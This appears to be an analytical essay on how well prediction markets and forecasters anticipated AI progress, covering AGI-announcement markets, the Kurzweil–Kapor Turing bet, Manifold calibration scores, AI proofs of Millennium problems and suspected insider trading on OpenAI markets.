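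In December 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance of an AGI announcement in 2026 at 11% to 15%, according to The Information. Polymarket Explorer recorded trades at 10.6 to 15 cents around 20 May 2026, and the price was 12 cents in early June.

If a market's price stays flat as its deadline approaches, the implied chance of the event happening in any given month is rising. A 13% chance for the whole year, spread evenly across the months, should have fallen to about 8% by early June, with seven months left (1 − 0.87^(7/12) ≈ 0.078). Traders at 12% either expected announcements to become more likely or hadn't corrected the price for the time that had passed. The second is quite possible, since only 504 people had traded, for a total of $78,000. Lost interest explains little of the gap, because at 4% a year, a seven-month wait takes about two cents off a dollar.

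On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported that he told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, noted that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI.

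Holders of No shares seem to have the better case, though not an overwhelming one, that Brockman's statement doesn't count. The rules ask for an announcement that OpenAI "has created" AGI, and he took care not to make one in the company's name. No holders can argue that he was only giving a personal opinion, especially since he invited others to make up their own minds. Yes holders can reply that the rules accept an official representative, and that the company's president clearly qualifies when speaking at a product launch. He said that the company had reached AGI, and the rules don't require a press release or a definition.

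The rules do little to settle such a dispute. They make OpenAI's official information the primary source but also allow a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's page *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the resolution criteria as having several sources and no tie-break. If someone challenges a proposed answer twice, holders of the UMA token have to decide what counts as an announcement.

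Kalshi's version is stricter. Under the rules reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. This would exclude most marketing language, and the word "officially" would probably exclude Brockman's remark too. The rules don't establish whether the announcement is true.

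Manifold's traders, betting on AGI itself, thought in December 2025 that it was about equally likely to arise before or after 2036, according to The Information. This is consistent with the 11% to 15% on the real-money sites, because that figure was about one company's statement in a single year. Somebody will eventually have to decide whether a given system is AGI, and the September briefing suggests that even a lab's president and his own company may disagree.

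### The Turing test

One way around this problem is to replace the word AGI with a test. In the Turing test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass by 2029. Manifold has a market on the outcome.

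The two men wrote unusually detailed terms. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to succeed in two ways:

1. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

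In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The judges, students and paid online participants, chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

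The result doesn't settle the bet, because Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a much harder test. Five minutes split between two conversations leaves time for small talk and perhaps one or two trick questions. In the two hours their test allows, a judge can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and see whether it remembers, or press it on a subject until it contradicts itself. A judge with that much time is also less likely to go by tone alone.

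How much this matters depends on how quickly a machine's chances of fooling a judge fall as the conversation goes on. If each of the three judges were independently fooled with probability p, the chance of fooling at least two would be 3p² − 2p³. That chance would be 82% at the five-minute test's rate of 73%, but 22% if two hours of questioning cut the rate to 30%. The computer would also have to do well enough in the ranking. Traders can't tell from Jones and Bergen's five-minute test which figure is nearer the truth.

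## Whether prices tracked AI progress

Judging how well prices tracked AI progress requires scoring many markets together, because a single outcome can make a bad forecast look good. Expertium's *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, published on LessWrong in August 2026, attempts this and separates AI from other subjects. Expertium used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to download all of Manifold's resolved Yes-or-No markets, except those resolved N/A, then dropped markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of the total. The analysis compares prices three days after a market opened, halfway through its life, and three days before it resolved.

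The scores for each topic are Brier skill scores, which measure how much prices improve on giving every question the topic's base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (base rate × (1 − base rate))

Of the 4,215 markets tagged AI, 31.8% resolved Yes. Answering 31.8% every time would give a Brier score of 0.318 × 0.682 = 0.217. The early prices had a skill score of 0.165, so their Brier score was 0.217 × (1 − 0.165), or about 0.181, a modest improvement. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score by sorting the questions into two equal piles and answering 13% for one and 51% for the other.

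| Manifold tag | Markets | Base rate | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| us-politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| mathematics | 400 | 34.7% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |

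Early prices on AI were less informative than early prices on US politics, but the gap had nearly disappeared by the time the markets closed. Distant questions were the hardest to predict. Across all subjects, the early price of a market that ran for about a year was hardly better than the base rate. Most of the accuracy came from the first Ṁ1,000 of trading, and trading beyond Ṁ10,000 did not improve it.

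A commenter objected that the filters depend on whether a market lasts a week and how many people eventually trade in it, which nobody knows when traders set the prices on its third day. This can bias the results. Suppose a market asks whether a lab will release a model this year, and the lab releases it on the fifth day. The market resolves Yes within a week, so the filter drops it. The remaining markets resolve Yes less often than traders had reason to expect on day three, so their prices look too high. Expertium found that early prices across the whole site were about 8 percentage points too high on average, and the filter may explain part of that.

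Expertium accepted the objection and planned to filter by scheduled closing date instead, but found that Manifold overwrites this date when a market resolves early. Expertium couldn't find a fix that kept the results easy to interpret and decided to hide the post. The scores are therefore rough. The 0.637 is also of limited use to someone reading a price today, who usually can't tell that a market is three days from resolving.

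Even perfect scores wouldn't reveal whether traders expected too much of AI or too little, because squaring an error removes its direction.

### Studies of real-money prices

The studies of Polymarket use far more data but cover little on AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and found that calibration depends on the subject. Political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political outcome priced at 70 cents a week before resolution had about an 83% chance of happening. The paper has no category for AI or technology. On Polymarket, technology launches fall under "Other" along with celebrity events and meme markets, and the paper's comparison of the two sites covers only sports, crypto and politics.

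One of Le's results might apply to AI markets, though Le didn't test this. More than a month before resolution, prices were too close to 50% in five of the six subjects on Kalshi. Le measures this with a slope, the number by which to multiply a price's log-odds to get the true log-odds, and the average slope that far ahead was 1.32. If AI markets had the same slope, a price of 20% would mean a probability of about 14%, and a price of 80% would mean about 86%. The cost of tying up money for a long time could produce this pattern.

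*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates two forecasts that a price combines, whether an event will happen and when. It uses sets of Polymarket questions that differ only in their deadlines. The price for the last deadline is the chance that the event happens within the period. Dividing an earlier deadline's price by that price gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier date, assuming it happens within the period. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and the data are also consistent with there being none.

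The paper covers geopolitical events such as military strikes and ceasefires and leaves other subjects to future work, but its method is easy to apply to the Astra release market. On 14 August 2026, traders gave an 89% chance of a release by 31 October and a 27% chance of one between 31 August and 15 September, the period in which OpenAI launched the model. These prices implied a 30% chance (0.27/0.89) that a release by the end of October would fall in that period. Someone who accepted the 89% but assumed the same risk of release each day would have put that chance at 24%, so traders knew slightly more about the date than such a person would. A single release proves little, and AI releases differ from wars because a company chooses the day and its staff may know it.

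Fan and colleagues also criticised how Polymarket measures its own accuracy. The company reported in 2025 that 90.4% of its markets were on the correct side of 50% a month before resolution. But 74% of its Yes-or-No markets resolved No, so a forecaster who always said No would be right about three times in four. Fan and colleagues preferred to measure how many of the events that happened had been priced at 50% or more beforehand. One day ahead, this was true of all 51 central-bank decisions in their data but only 56% of the geopolitical events. Manifold's price for the 2025 Olympiad gold was also below that threshold, at 45% three days before the exam.

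### Too slow or too fast

A survey offers better evidence on whether forecasters expected too much or too little progress, because participants forecast quantities as well as probabilities. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared the 421 participants' answers with what happened. No money was at stake, and most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X.

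| Measure | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

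The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The close forecast on FrontierMath is less impressive because OpenAI's o3 raised the top score to 24% while the survey was under way. Some forecasters expected labs to keep quiet about high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

The participants' largest error was underestimating revenue. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Participants underestimated revenue even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They overestimated public concern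 about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who were sceptical of fast progress, published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones were high scores on three benchmarks, Olympiad gold, a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, a robot that unloads a dishwasher and a nearly faultless self-driving Tesla. Barnett conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline. Barnett said he had lost because he expected slow progress, but also because he hadn't extrapolated the benchmark trends. He was surprised that more people hadn't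 taken the bet.

Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 9% in September 2024 and 8% in February 2025. Those prices implied that slow progress was unlikely, but they deserve hardly any credit as forecasts because both men had already given up on the bet.

### The Millennium problems

Traders were much too slow to price in AI progress in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and six were still open when 2026 began. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, as Scientific American reported. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, found with Claude. The next day, independent mathematicians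 confirmed by computer that every step was valid, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. That same month, traders in Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. These can't both have been good estimates of the same probability, and the second market had only 46 traders. By February 2026, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* stood at 50%. OpenAI's announcement came seven months later.

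Some prices did move in the right direction. One market asked whether AI would solve any of 129 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, the Riemann hypothesis among them. The chance of this happening before 2027 was 13% in December 2025, in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, and 29% by April 2026. For a Yes outcome, those prices have Brier scores of 0.76 and 0.50, so even the better one is twice as bad as always answering 50%. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave 75% to no proof at all in February 2026, though only 16 people had traded. (In April, traders gave OpenAI a 3% chance of being first to prove the hypothesis that year, in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. They were right to doubt it, but only because Anthropic got there first.)

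People who forecast without betting did no better. In November 2025, the median date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was December 2059, according to a list beside Metaculus' *Next Millenium Prize Problem Solved by AI*. Just before the proof was announced, the site's projection was about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He thought forecasters really expected a somewhat earlier date, since many don't update their numbers, but still one well after 2026.

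Strict rules may explain part of the markets' error. Manifold's market on a Millennium problem before 2030 requires a peer-reviewed paper or official acceptance, and people may not contribute any new mathematical insight. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting before Claude far outpaced him, so the Riemann proof might not qualify. Kalshi's market tracked the mathematics even less directly, since it was on when the Clay Institute would announce a prize. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed the chance of an announcement before 2027 as 3%. That price may prove sensible, because in December the institute said it wouldn't pay until mathematicians understood the Riemann proof and broadly accepted it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

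But the market on 129 conjectures did not depend on prizes or journals, and its prices were low too. Traders mostly failed to foresee how good AI would become at mathematics. Mathematics also has by far the lowest scores of the five tags in Expertium's table, which covers markets that had resolved before either proof.

The Riemann proof then raised the price of a real-money bet that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. The price rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

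### Whose knowledge the prices held

According to Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude finished the Riemann proof four days before he announced it. Anyone who knew could have gained a lot of reputation on Metaculus by predicting it, but apparently nobody tried. People with inside knowledge of OpenAI's products do seem to have bet on what they knew.

The four accounts that profited from GPT-5.2's release in December 2025 had placed their bets within the week before it. That could be luck or good guesswork, but early in 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the original report in WIRED, which also describes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket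 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI, going back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 of the wallets, all new, bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet again.

A flagged wallet doesn't necessarily belong to an insider. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that David Szakonyi, who co-founded a group that looks for insider trading on military markets, warned that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets. One person can also own many wallets. People were speculating intensely in public about Altman's return, so an outsider could have made that bet.

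Other research suggests that a few traders supply most of the information in prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They attributed most of the movement of prices towards the right answer to 3.14% of the accounts, and identified 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. If they are right, most of the informed accounts were not suspected insiders, and skilled outsiders were responsible for much of the movement.

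Insiders don't need a financial motive to trade on what they know. Trading on a play-money Manifold market revealed the Statement on AI Risk before the Center for AI Safety published it in May 2023. The one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and heads of AI labs, compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* draws on conversations with some of the insiders who traded and with Dan Hendrycks, the center's director.

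The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that insider trading should only make prices more accurate. He says it hurts the traders on the other side but helps everyone who consults the price to learn something. This argument is persuasive for a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI will release a model next week. It is weaker over the long run, because outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, which would leave insiders with no one to profit from.

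Accuracy that comes from insiders is also poor evidence of public foresight. If an OpenAI employee pushes the price of a release to 95%, the market gets an excellent Brier score because of inside information. This may partly explain why Manifold showed more skill on questions about OpenAI than on questions about AI in general, since employees of the major labs use the site, but the OpenAI questions may also have been easier. The best test of foresight would be questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as whether AI will solve a famous problem within five years. Early prices on such questions were hardly more accurate than the base rate.

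OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, and names prediction markets. The Information reports that other companies have been making sure their insider trading rules for stocks also cover these sites. If Alexander is right, effective rules of this kind make prices less accurate, and make any accuracy that remains more impressive.

Some of the traders are now AI systems. One account that commented on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* is run by three Claude Opus 4.6 agents that trade on the site. It isn't clear that such traders improve prices much. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, includes questions from markets and gives forecasters the current price. By 11 August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of those with enough resolved questions did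 worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of human superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

AI models can underestimate AI progress as badly as people do. Mowshowitz describes how Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. He thought Claude's biggest mistake was overlooking that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.
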